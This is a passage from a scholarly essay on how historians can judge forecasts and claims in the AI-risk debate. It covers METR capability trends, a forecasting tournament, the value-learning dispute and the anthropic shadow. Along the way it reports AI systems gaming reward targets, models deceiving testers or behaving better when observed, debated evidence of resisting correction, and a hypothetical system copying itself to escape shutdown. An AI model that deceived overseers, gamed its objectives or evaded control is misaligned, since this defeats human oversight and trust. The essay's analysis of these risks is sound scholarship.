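Burden and colleagues end by writing that humanity is in "a race against time", and that people owe it to everyone alive and to the future to "redouble our efforts". This appeal would suit a policy paper, and they never pretended to be neutral. But it changes how the preceding history reads, because every earlier step now leads towards work that readers are asked to support. Yampolskiy's paper is structured similarly and ends with ways to change sceptics' minds.

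Ballatore and Natale have more trouble with their ending because they had promised not to take sides. They say they "remain epistemologically agnostic" about whether human-level AI is possible, but in the same sentence they call it "technically remote". Their conclusion warns that hopes of reaching it "are still likely to be disappointed". Their explanation doesn't need this forecast. They probably added it because another failure seems like the natural ending to a history of repeated failures.

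A historian can avoid assuming an answer by ending at an event that has already happened. In 2009 a panel of AI researchers doubted that an intelligence explosion would occur, and in 2023 the UN Secretary-General said that scientists had identified extinction from AI as a danger. A history of how the idea spread between these two events would have the same beginning and end however the question of AI risk is settled.

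### Whether such a history is lifeless or evasive

The third account of Good's paper is also the dullest, and van den Akker's discussion of the *Odyssey* helps to explain why. The audience knows that Odysseus is alive while his son does not, and much of what makes a story tragic or comic comes from such gaps in knowledge. Readers of a history of AI risk cannot know more than its characters about whether the catastrophe will come, and stylish writing cannot make up for that loss.

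But this is only one outcome, and readers know many others. They know that neural networks, which Good favoured in 1965, became the basis of modern AI, and that Yudkowsky's institute gave up trying to build the machine it was founded to build. Historians may freely use a narrative sentence such as "In 1965 Good bet on the method that would eventually succeed", because both the bet and the success have happened.

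Historians can also write about what people were trying to do. Van den Akker discusses Danto's example of Frederick, the ruler of the Palatinate, who tried to regain the crown of Bohemia during the Thirty Years War. Even the Ideal Chronicler could have written that Frederick was trying to regain the crown, and the sentence would have stayed true if he had succeeded. Likewise, a historian can write that Yudkowsky was trying to work out what goals a machine could safely have, or that Gebru was trying to make companies answer for harms they had already done. Most of the drama in the AI dispute comes from such efforts and from the people who obstructed them.

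There is reason to be stricter about histories of AI risk than about other histories, even though all history is provisional. Danto thought that nobody could describe an event completely, because later events keep giving it new significance. But this doesn't make the old descriptions false. The Thirty Years War will still have begun in 1618 whatever happens in Europe from now on, whereas "Good foresaw the danger" may never have been true.

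The charge of evasion is more serious, because a historian who writes "predicted" may look like a coward if AI is about to cause a catastrophe. But historians who are convinced of either answer can say so openly, as long as they don't use that conviction to explain what other people believed. Writing "foresaw" is more evasive, because the historian then asserts that the danger is real without arguing for it. Barrat uses dramatic phrases, but he ends his chapter the right way, by writing that he and Good "both believed the intelligence explosion wouldn't end well". This tells readers where he stands and will be true whatever happens.

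## Judging parts of the dispute while the whole stays open

I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 failed, but nobody can yet test his claim that people would be safe only if the machine was docile. A historian can record that the forecast was wrong before the question of docility is settled. Most positions on AI risk also combine several claims, some of which evidence has already settled.

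Swoboda and colleagues divide the usual case for a catastrophe into steps. The first is that people find it hard to specify what they want from a machine, as King Midas discovered when his wish turned his food to gold. The second is that a machine will probably find it useful to keep running, gather resources and protect its goal, whatever that goal is. The third is that a machine that can improve itself may soon be far more intelligent than people. The last is that when people try to correct the machine, it will resist and win because it can outthink them. Someone can accept the first step and reject the rest. Evidence for one step may give little support to the others, since a machine that misreads its instructions could still be easy to switch off.

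### Seven claims and their status

Many of these claims have authors and dates. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned people to make sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced systems would protect themselves and their goals. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that a machine might behave well while it was weak so that people would trust it. In 2016 Nate Soares, a researcher at Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, wrote that it would be hard to extract human preferences safely. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that progress would be gradual. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might overtake people, with 2027 as the most likely year.

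A question is settled when competent people in both camps accept the same answer, and partly settled when they agree on the answer to only part of it.

| Claim | Who held it, and when | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI abilities would grow very fast | Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Very fast growth on tasks with checkable answers, weaker results where work needs judgment | Partly settled: true of checkable tasks |
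| Progress would be gradual | Christiano, 2018 | No large jumps up to 2025, then signs that AI is speeding up AI research | Open |
| Systems would pursue a measured target against its intended purpose | Wiener, 1960 | Many documented cases | Settled: they do |
| Systems would deceive the people watching them | Bostrom, 2014 | Several laboratories report cases in tests, and researchers dispute the cause | Partly settled: it happens in tests |
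| It would be hard to get human-like judgments of good and bad outcomes from a machine | Soares, 2016 | Language models judge ordinary cases about as people do | Partly settled: mostly against the claim |
| Advanced systems would resist correction to protect their goals | Omohundro, 2008 | Test results that researchers interpret differently | Open |
| Advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, or would if not prevented | Good, 1998 | None so far, which is weak evidence either way | Open |

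### How fast

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do, rating each task by how long it takes people. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

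The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact, although other people failed and nobody completed some of the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. A historian can therefore be more confident that horizons doubled about three times a year than that they had reached 27 hours.

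A computer can check the answers to these tasks, and models do less well on other tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

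In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam blames the gap on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks, while real work is messy. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff give to a model may be impossible, which would lower the companies' figures. Both sets of numbers could be accurate, because they measure different work. A historian can therefore safely write that AI abilities grew very fast only if they specify which abilities.

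### Gradual or sudden

"Sudden" can mean that progress jumps above its earlier trend, or only that it is too fast for people to adapt to. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, addresses the first meaning. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments that much larger training efforts would push the time horizon to about eight hours by August 2025. The horizon did not reach that length, and there were no very large jumps. Its doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days (3.6 months), although METR has changed its tasks since the earlier estimates. Progress this smooth may still be sudden in the second sense, for example to a government that takes two years to pass a law.

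The trend may not continue, because AI has begun to do AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the effect. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

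Christiano now expects something close to the sudden case. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano said in November that very rapid progress was likely very soon and that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. A historian can write that progress was gradual up to 2025, but cannot say whether Christiano's 2018 argument was right.

### Targets and deception

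In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, and never finished the race, but the program still scored higher than human players.

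Researchers have since collected many such cases, and people who think a catastrophe very unlikely can accept them. A more serious recent case may belong with them. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to OpenAI's own report of a breach of its infrastructure during an evaluation in July. But the boat did not resist when the researchers turned it off. Wiener's claim is settled because it is modest, and the larger conclusion also depends on the later steps of the argument.

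The evidence that models deceive people is clearer than the explanation for it. Several laboratories have described tests in which models misled people about their own actions, or behaved better when they seemed to recognise a test. Researchers often build these tests to see whether deception is possible at all, so the results do not show how common it is in ordinary use. A model might deceive people to protect a goal, as Bostrom suggested, because it has learned that hiding a mistake earns a higher score, or because it is imitating stories about deceitful machines. Each explanation implies a different danger, and a historian who writes that Bostrom's prediction "came true" has chosen the first.

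### Forecasts that failed in both camps

In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another commenter's line that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". By 2023 language models understood English sentences well but had no such control. His colleague Rob Bensinger later admitted that the two of them had not expected AI to use language so well before it could match people in science.

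Yann LeCun has long dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. In January 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told an interviewer that no language model, however large, would learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots trained mainly on text were correctly answering questions about situations like this.

Yudkowsky and LeCun disagree about almost everything else, but both underestimated what a program could learn from text. Neither mistake settles the central question, but Yudkowsky's weakens any argument that relied on AI acquiring language late, and LeCun's weakens any argument that models could not be dangerous because they could not learn about the physical world.

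A forecast can also be judged a failure too early. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40. In March METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. But in November METR's figure, measured on new tasks, was 27 hours, close to the original prediction. A historian who had recorded the forecast as a failure in March would have had to reconsider that judgment in November.

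### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Single mistakes like these are easy to pick selectively, so a fairer test is to ask many people the same questions and later compare their answers with what happened. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 superforecasters. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes superforecasters as people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

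The participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts, and also written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, because they wanted to know whether opponents could persuade one another. Debate barely narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters' figure was 0.38%.

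Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, exam questions in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. A fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

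| AI result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts were the more worried group, but their smaller error doesn't by itself show that they understood AI better or that their estimate of the danger deserves more trust. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, and there their forecast was less accurate. They predicted that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally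 accurate.

The institute also compared individuals. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy so far and looked at how much risk each group saw by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, so the better forecasters were about as worried as the worse ones.

For now, these participants' track records give no reason to believe one side about extinction over the other. That does not show that the high and low estimates are equally good. The check covered only thirty-eight questions, many of them about things that change slowly or rarely happen. Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Skill at such questions may have little to do with judging an event without precedent, and none of the four AI results concerned whether AI systems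 would obey people.

### Why speed and danger are separate

A forecast of catastrophe combines at least two estimates: the chance that people will build advanced AI by some date, and the chance that it will cause a catastrophe if they do. Suppose that in 2022 Ann gave a 90% chance of advanced AI by 2040 and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it came, which multiply to an overall risk of 0.9%. Suppose Ben gave 30% for each, which multiply to 9%.

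If advanced AI arrives in 2035, Ann will have forecast its speed better than Ben. Her estimate of the risk will rise to 1%, and his will rise to 30%, so Ben will be much more worried after learning that he was wrong about speed. But the arrival date will not have tested either person's second estimate. Someone who adopts Ann's 1% because she was right about speed is treating an untested estimate as a successful forecast.

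People who expect fast progress have also never agreed about where it leads. Fisher and Severini describe how the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted from the trend in computer chips that human and machine intelligence would merge in the mid-2040s, which he called humanity's destiny. Yudkowsky also expected superintelligence, but feared it. If superintelligence comes soon, both will have been right to take it seriously.

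Timing still matters to the argument. Anyone who was calm only because advanced AI seemed a century away needs another reason to stay calm if it is five years away. By November 2026, the news was covering changes of mind about timing. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. A reader could easily mistake an admission of error about timing for a concession about danger.

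### Good arguments and lucky guesses

Judgments of outcome can differ from judgments of reasoning, because a conclusion can be true or false whether the argument for it is good or bad.

A historian can already write that Christiano argued well for gradual progress in 2018, even though his conclusion may turn out to be false. He had plenty of support from the history of technology, and the next seven years fitted his view. If AI research by machines produces an abrupt jump in 2027, his conclusion will have been false, but that won't change the evidence he had in 2018.

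Fisher and Severini recount that in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He had derived a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal output doubled, then applied it to human thought. The prediction failed, but if the intelligence explosion that Lifland and colleagues now expect does come in 2027, Adams will have missed by only two years, 118 years in advance. Coming that close would be luck, because the output of Victorian coal mines is no evidence of when machines will be able to do research. William Pickering has already been luckier, since his theory about the moon had America and the Old World once joined, and they were.

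A history that ranked people only by outcomes could end up placing Adams above Christiano.

### What language models know about human values

In 2007 Yudkowsky published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a parable about an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that grants wishes by changing the odds of events. A man whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre. The building explodes and throws her out, which satisfies the wish because he did not specify that she should be alive. Ten years later Soares gave a talk about the broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called the story "pretty realistic" by the standards of fiction about AI.

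Language models rarely behave like the broom. If someone asks GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, how to get a parent out of a fire, the answer will be about getting the parent out alive, even if the question doesn't specify that. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger more hopeful.

Barnett distinguished three things a machine might do: understand what people value, give people usable judgments by reliably telling good outcomes from bad ones when asked, and care about those values and act on them. He agreed that the three men had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and had always thought it hard to make one care about them. But he claimed that they had also expected trouble getting usable judgments, and that GPT-4 had made this look much easier. Soares had written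 in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task".

Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that his critics had misunderstood the parable. In 2007 he would have said that a superintelligence could obviously predict what people want for their relatives. The parable was about how much information someone has to get into a machine's preferences, perhaps tens of thousands of yes-or-no answers, and not about how hard that would be. A machine needs only knowledge to predict what people would say, so a model's success at this does not show that anyone can make a superintelligence want the same things.

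Barnett replied that models both predict what users want and do it. Another commenter agreed but mentioned exceptions, such as a model that writes rhymes when someone asks for a poem without them. Barnett allowed that the old warnings might apply only to systems far more capable than GPT-4, but he asked at what level of capability the trouble should then start. As a test, he asked whether it would count against Yudkowsky's theory if a model could do long computer tasks as well as the top 1% of people, carried out instructions as intended, and let people shut it down.

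Part of this dispute is about what people meant, and a historian can investigate that from dated texts. Yudkowsky's account of his own parable may be right, since the parable features no AI, but it does not cover what Soares said in the 2017 talk. Soares called it critical both to design a good way for a machine to learn values and to make sure that the machine then pursues what it has learned. That supports Barnett's view that the institute expected both to be hard. A year after the exchange, one reader noted that people find it difficult to remember changing their minds, and another recommended the comments that readers had left on the parable in 2007. Those comments are better evidence of how people understood the parable then than Yudkowsky's explanation in 2024.

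The evidence from language models therefore counts only moderately against one part of the early warnings. GPT-4's judgments are reliable on ordinary requests, but a powerful system that searched for the outcome GPT-4 rated highest might find a strange one that GPT-4 had rated highly by mistake. Early writers on AI risk discussed this problem at length. Whether people can make a superintelligence care remains open.

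People used to fear that a machine would understand human values only once it was too powerful to correct. The reply to Yudkowsky that makes the best use of the new evidence is that the understanding came first, so engineers can now train systems to act on it. They still have to find out whether a system that passes the training cares about those values or has only learned to appear to.

### Rules for provisional verdicts

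Verdicts of this kind need a date. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median forecasts were later, as they explained in a note in November 2025. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that AI would outdo the best human AI researchers before 2029. That November, after METR's report on Anthropic, he and his colleagues all thought 2027 likely. A critic who called the scenario too fast in August could have looked hasty in November, and may look right again in 2028.

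Each verdict also needs a level of confidence, as Messinger, Metzler and Price gave to each of their charges about cold fusion, and a statement of what would reverse it. Barnett asked Yudkowsky for such a statement. If a historian cannot think of anything that would reverse a verdict, it may rest on loyalty to a camp.

| Verdict as of December 2026 | Confidence | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
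| Yudkowsky and Bensinger wrongly expected fluent language to come late | Near-certain | An earlier text in which they predicted the opposite |
| LeCun was wrong about what models could learn from text | High | Evidence that the models had learned it from images or from human corrections |
| Time horizons on checkable software tasks doubled about three times a year | High | Evidence that METR's hardest tasks went to its most skilled people, which would distort the trend |
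| Soares overestimated how hard it would be to get usable judgments of value from a machine | Moderate | Models whose judgments fail when a powerful system searches for outcomes they approve |

A historian has to hold both camps to the same standard. Yudkowsky made his 2010 remark in a website comment and LeCun made his in a long conversation, so a historian who excuses one as informal must excuse the other. A historian who credits one forecaster for giving a 9% chance to an event that happened must also credit everyone else who gave it 9%, including people whose other opinions the historian dislikes. It helps to swap the names in a draft of each verdict and see whether it still seems fair.

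### Whether small verdicts bring back Whig history

Someone could object that a list of settled claims is still Whig history, applied claim by claim. The historian gives Yudkowsky a point for one claim and takes one away for another, instead of writing that he foresaw the danger. Readers will add up the points and treat the total as a verdict on the risk of catastrophe.

The total would also be biased, because some claims can be checked sooner than others. Researchers can measure what a model does within weeks of its release, but may wait decades to learn whether superintelligence obeys people. An early score will therefore consist mostly of claims about speed, and will favour people who expected fast progress, whether they feared or welcomed it. The calm forecasters of 2022 score badly partly because nobody can yet check the forecast that mattered most to them, that humanity would survive.

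Butterfield objected to historians who made the present the point of the story, not to saying that people in the past were wrong. A historian can say that LeCun was wrong about tables without casting him as an obstacle to progress. The historian also must not use that verdict to explain why LeCun believed what he did, and still has to find out what persuaded him and what persuaded Bensinger.

The bias in timing is harder to remove. Historians can reduce it by listing the claims before checking any of them, and by printing the open claims beside the settled ones without adding up a total. They should take the list from the debates of the period, because people in 2026 care about different things. According to Barnett, many writers on AI safety around 2015 imagined a machine that would follow a formally specified goal to the letter. A list drawn up today would start with language models, which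 hardly anyone was arguing about then.

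## What would settle the question, and who could record it

Evidence may settle one component claim after another and still leave the central question open. Disputes often end before anyone has found the answer. *Scientific Controversies* (1987), edited by the philosophers Engelhardt and Caplan, collects essays on how disputes about science end. Its main cases are the supposed cancer drug Laetrile, the classification of homosexuality as a disease, workplace safety standards, and nuclear power.

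### Five kinds of closure

Tom Beauchamp distinguished five kinds of closure in the book's first chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987). Vallverdú (2005) lists them in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, a study of the long quarrel over the sweetener saccharin.

| Kind of closure | What ends the dispute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | A result that both sides' standards oblige them to accept | The Sudbury observatory showed in 2002 that solar neutrinos change type |
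| Consensus | Experts agree that the evidence is sufficient, without one decisive result | By 1975 almost every physicist had rejected Weber's gravitational waves |
| Procedure | People follow a rule that they set up beforehand | In 1974 American psychiatrists voted to uphold the removal of homosexuality from their list of disorders |
| Negotiation | The parties make a deal | In 1977 the US Congress kept saccharin on sale, with a warning label |
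| Natural death | The participants die or turn to other problems | Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Camillo Golgi never agreed whether nerve cells are separate |

The history of saccharin shows that some of these endings had little to do with evidence. Several European governments banned it before the First World War, largely to protect their income from sugar. They allowed it when the war made sugar scarce, banned it again afterwards, and allowed it once more in the Second World War. The deal of 1977 followed experiments in which rats developed bladder tumours, and it ended the argument about sales. The argument about cancer lasted until 2000, when Congress dropped the warning label after toxicologists had concluded that the tumours came from a process that does not occur in people.

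Governments also copy one another. In 1969 the United States banned cyclamate, another sweetener, and within three days Sweden and Finland were preparing to ban it too, without having tested it themselves. Vallverdú calls this mimetic closure. If one country's institute declares an AI system safe and twenty others accept its finding, a historian should count one judgment, not 21.

People may disagree about which kind of closure occurred. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards give two accounts of how the dispute over vitamin C and cancer ended. In one, the Mayo Clinic's trials refuted Linus Pauling. In the other, Pauling's opponents denied him a professional platform and blocked further trials. A historian can check who rejected his replies, and on what grounds, without knowing whether vitamin C works against cancer.

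### How the AI dispute could close

A sound argument could more easily establish that the danger is real than that it isn't. If AI systems took control of the world and left people alive, few of the survivors would still dispute the danger. No single event could show as clearly that a catastrophe will never come. That conclusion is more likely to come from expert consensus, perhaps after decades of living with systems that surpass people at almost everything.

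A procedure such as outside review could settle the argument about a particular system. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), outside evaluators examined part of a risk report by Anthropic. Their evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anyone who later wants to judge whether such a review was right will need the removed passages too.

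Governments could also negotiate a limit on AI development without agreeing about the risk of extinction. Some might sign because they feared a catastrophe, and others to hold back a rival or protect jobs. The treaty would end the policy dispute, but it could make the central question harder to answer, because nobody would build the systems the two sides disagreed about.

### Why quiet years settle so little

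When Wegener argued that continents move, they had been moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the evidence was already on the sea floor. An AI catastrophe that has not happened has left no evidence to find. Each year without one is some evidence against the danger, but usually not much.

Suppose Clara gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2040 and Omar gives 1%. A historian in 2026 finds them equally credible, so each view starts with a probability of 0.5. If people survive to 2040 without a catastrophe, Clara will have given that result a probability of 0.80, and Omar 0.99. The historian should multiply each starting probability by the probability that the view gave to what happened:

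- Clara: 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.400
- Omar: 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

Dividing each number by their total, 0.895, gives about 0.45 for Clara's view and 0.55 for Omar's, so fourteen quiet years have moved the odds only slightly from even. A catastrophe would have moved them to 95 to 5 in Clara's favour. If both gave the same figures for every later period of 14 years, it would take almost two centuries without a catastrophe for the probability of Omar's view to reach 95%.

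Humanity's survival is much stronger evidence against bold forecasts of catastrophe than against cautious ones. If one person gives a 90% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 1%, a reader might start with even odds on which of them is right. If 2031 arrives without a catastrophe, those odds should shift to about 9 to 91 against the first person. Survival cannot test a bare claim that AI "could" kill everyone, so a historian should record the dates and odds that people gave.

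Historians who check forecasts too early can wrongly conclude that forecasters underestimated the risk. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes this bias and finds it in data from the forecasting website Metaculus. The question "Will this happen by 2040?" can be answered yes in 2032, but it can't be answered no until 2040 is over. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten kinds of AI accident a 30% chance of happening by 2040. Two happen by 2032 and a third in 2038. In 2032 only the questions about the first two are settled, both as yes, so the forecaster seems to have greatly underestimated the risk. In 2041 all ten are settled and three have happened, as the forecast implied. Historians can avoid the bias by waiting for the deadline before scoring any of the questions.

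### Danger averted and danger absent

A warning about AI may lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts, as an engineer's flood warning may lead a town to build a levee that keeps it dry. The historical record would then show no disaster, just as it would if there had never been a danger.

Three sorts of evidence can help to tell the two apart:

- **Cases without the precaution.** Italy spent much less than the United States on repairing computers before 2000, and it had few serious failures either. This suggests that some of the American repairs were unnecessary, although Italy also relied less on computers and used software that foreign companies had already repaired.
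- **Tests of the mechanism.** Programmers could set the clock of an unrepaired computer forward to 2000 and see whether it failed. Many did fail, so the fault was real even if its consequences would have been small.
- **Damage before the precaution took effect.** Chemists warned in 1974 that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 research flights found that ozone was scarcest where a chlorine compound from these gases was most abundant. Governments agreed that year to restrict the gases. Few people now say that the danger was imaginary, because part of it had already arrived.

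All of these have counterparts in AI, but with gaps for the most serious harms. Researchers can compare how many accidents careful and careless developers have, but they cannot make that comparison for extinction, because it would kill everyone, whichever developer caused it. They can remove the safeguards from a weak system and watch what it does, but doing the same with a very powerful one could cause the disaster they wanted to study. The most useful evidence may be records of early damage, such as logs of actions that a safeguard blocked.

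Whether a warning changed what people did is a separate question from whether it was true, and easier to answer. A dated memo might show that a company delayed a product because of a particular paper. That would prove the warning had influence, but not that it was true, since false warnings can also influence people.

### What extinction would do to the record

Historians can sometimes estimate how many records are missing. *On the transmission of texts* (2025) estimates that 40 to 50% of the works in one group of medieval texts survive, but only about 1% of the copies. A simpler method estimates the number of lost works from those that survive in only one or two copies. If 100 works survive in one copy and 50 in two, the estimate is 100² ÷ (2 × 50), or 100 lost works. The method is rough, and in the paper's simulations it made survival look about twice as high as it was. It still gives historians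 an estimate, but human extinction would leave no historians to make one.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this distorts estimates of danger even while people are alive. They called the disasters that nobody could have survived to observe the anthropic shadow. Their example is a huge volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given period and a 10% chance of leaving human survivors. Imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth:

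1. On 500 planets there is no eruption, and people survive on all of them.
2. On the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive on 50.
3. That leaves 550 planets with people, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past.

The survivors' records therefore suggest a risk of about 9%, when the true figure is 50%. The error is larger for deadlier disasters. If a kind of disaster left no survivors, no one would find one in their past, however common it was. Ćirković and colleagues used this to criticise a well-known reassurance about particle colliders, that cosmic rays had struck the Earth at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. They thought there was a better argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, which used the ages of planets. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets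 that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so this method puts the rate below one in a billion per year.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that the historical record is a fair guide. Someone who already knows that the chance of an eruption is one in two should expect to find about one for every eleven periods of the past. But finding one in eleven is not enough to conclude that the chance is one in two. Survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, because planets where they are common mostly have no one left. That evidence lowers the estimate by as much as the anthropic shadow raises it.

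A calculation supports Thomas's argument. Suppose people find one eruption in eleven periods of their past, and they had a 10% chance of surviving it. That history is about 72 times more likely if the chance of an eruption is one in eleven per period than if it is one in two. The 10% applies in both cases, so it cancels out. Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She studies the Earth's rocks and uses the observed frequency of eruptions to estimate their probability. Jack, who lives on Earth, can study the same rocks and should reach the same conclusion, even though he would not exist if an eruption had been fatal.

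Thomas's reply is persuasive, but it assumes that the number of people who will exist should not affect how anyone reasons about an ordinary chance, which supporters of the "doomsday argument" deny. They treat each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, and infer from our early place in the order that not many more will follow. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) shows that the result depends on which group is counted. Counting all mammals or all animals instead of all humans gives a longer future for that larger group. An argument whose conclusion depends on such a choice seems unlikely to settle the AI dispute.

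The anthropic shadow has little bearing on AI. Ćirković and colleagues say that deep history reveals little about most human-made dangers, and the geological record contains no earlier AI systems. Writers on AI do sometimes argue from the deep past, however. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) compares the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* with the much longer histories of other living species, and draws lessons for artificial general intelligence. It concedes that this comparison leaves out extinct species.

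A simpler selection effect will shape the histories themselves. Everyone who writes about AI risk in 2100 will have survived until then, so they will all report that AI has not killed everyone. However many of them report it, this is a single observation and should change the odds between Clara and Omar only once. Readers may mistake the writers' agreement for strong evidence that the warnings were wrong.

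Historians might survive a permanent loss of control. If they were free to publish, they could record that people had not controlled some system since, say, 2035, but not that the loss was permanent, because whenever they wrote, people might still regain control later.

### Endings short of an answer

The dispute may end by settling only a lesser question than the central one. The sentences in this table are invented, but a historian could face similar choices.

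| Ending | What a historian could write | What would still be a guess |
|---|---|---|
| A lesser disaster | "An AI system caused an accident that killed 4,000 people" | "It was a foretaste of something worse" |
| A near miss | "An engineer shut the system down after it had copied itself to other computers" | "She saved the world" |
| A strong demonstration of safety | "Systems of this design obeyed their operators for 30 years" | "The warnings of the 2020s were false" |
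| Loss of interest | "After 2035 few researchers wrote about extinction" | "The danger had passed" |

A lesser disaster would probably strengthen both camps. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, opponents of nuclear power said the accident proved them right. Supporters pointed out that the containment building had held and that nobody had died. After an AI accident, the historian could establish how many people died and whether someone had misused the system or it had acted against its operators' wishes. Evidence that it had acted against their wishes would support one step in the argument for catastrophe. Many people would call the accident a "warning shot", thereby assuming that a larger disaster is coming.

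A historian who calls an event a near miss has to show what would have happened if nobody had intervened. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite alarm about American missiles was false. Historians still disagree about how close this came to nuclear war, since his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. Even so, near misses can be better evidence of risk than a count of years without a disaster. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the decades since 1945 give a misleading impression of safety. A list of false alarms, with the reasons each went no further, would help readers judge whether luck had much to do with the absence of nuclear war.

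The public did not learn about Petrov until the 1990s, and it now depends on companies to disclose near misses in AI. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with revealing alarming incidents in August 2026 that it did not have to disclose, provided it was not leaving out the worst. A company that reports ten incidents may be more honest than one that reports none, so no one can tell from the counts which company is more dangerous.

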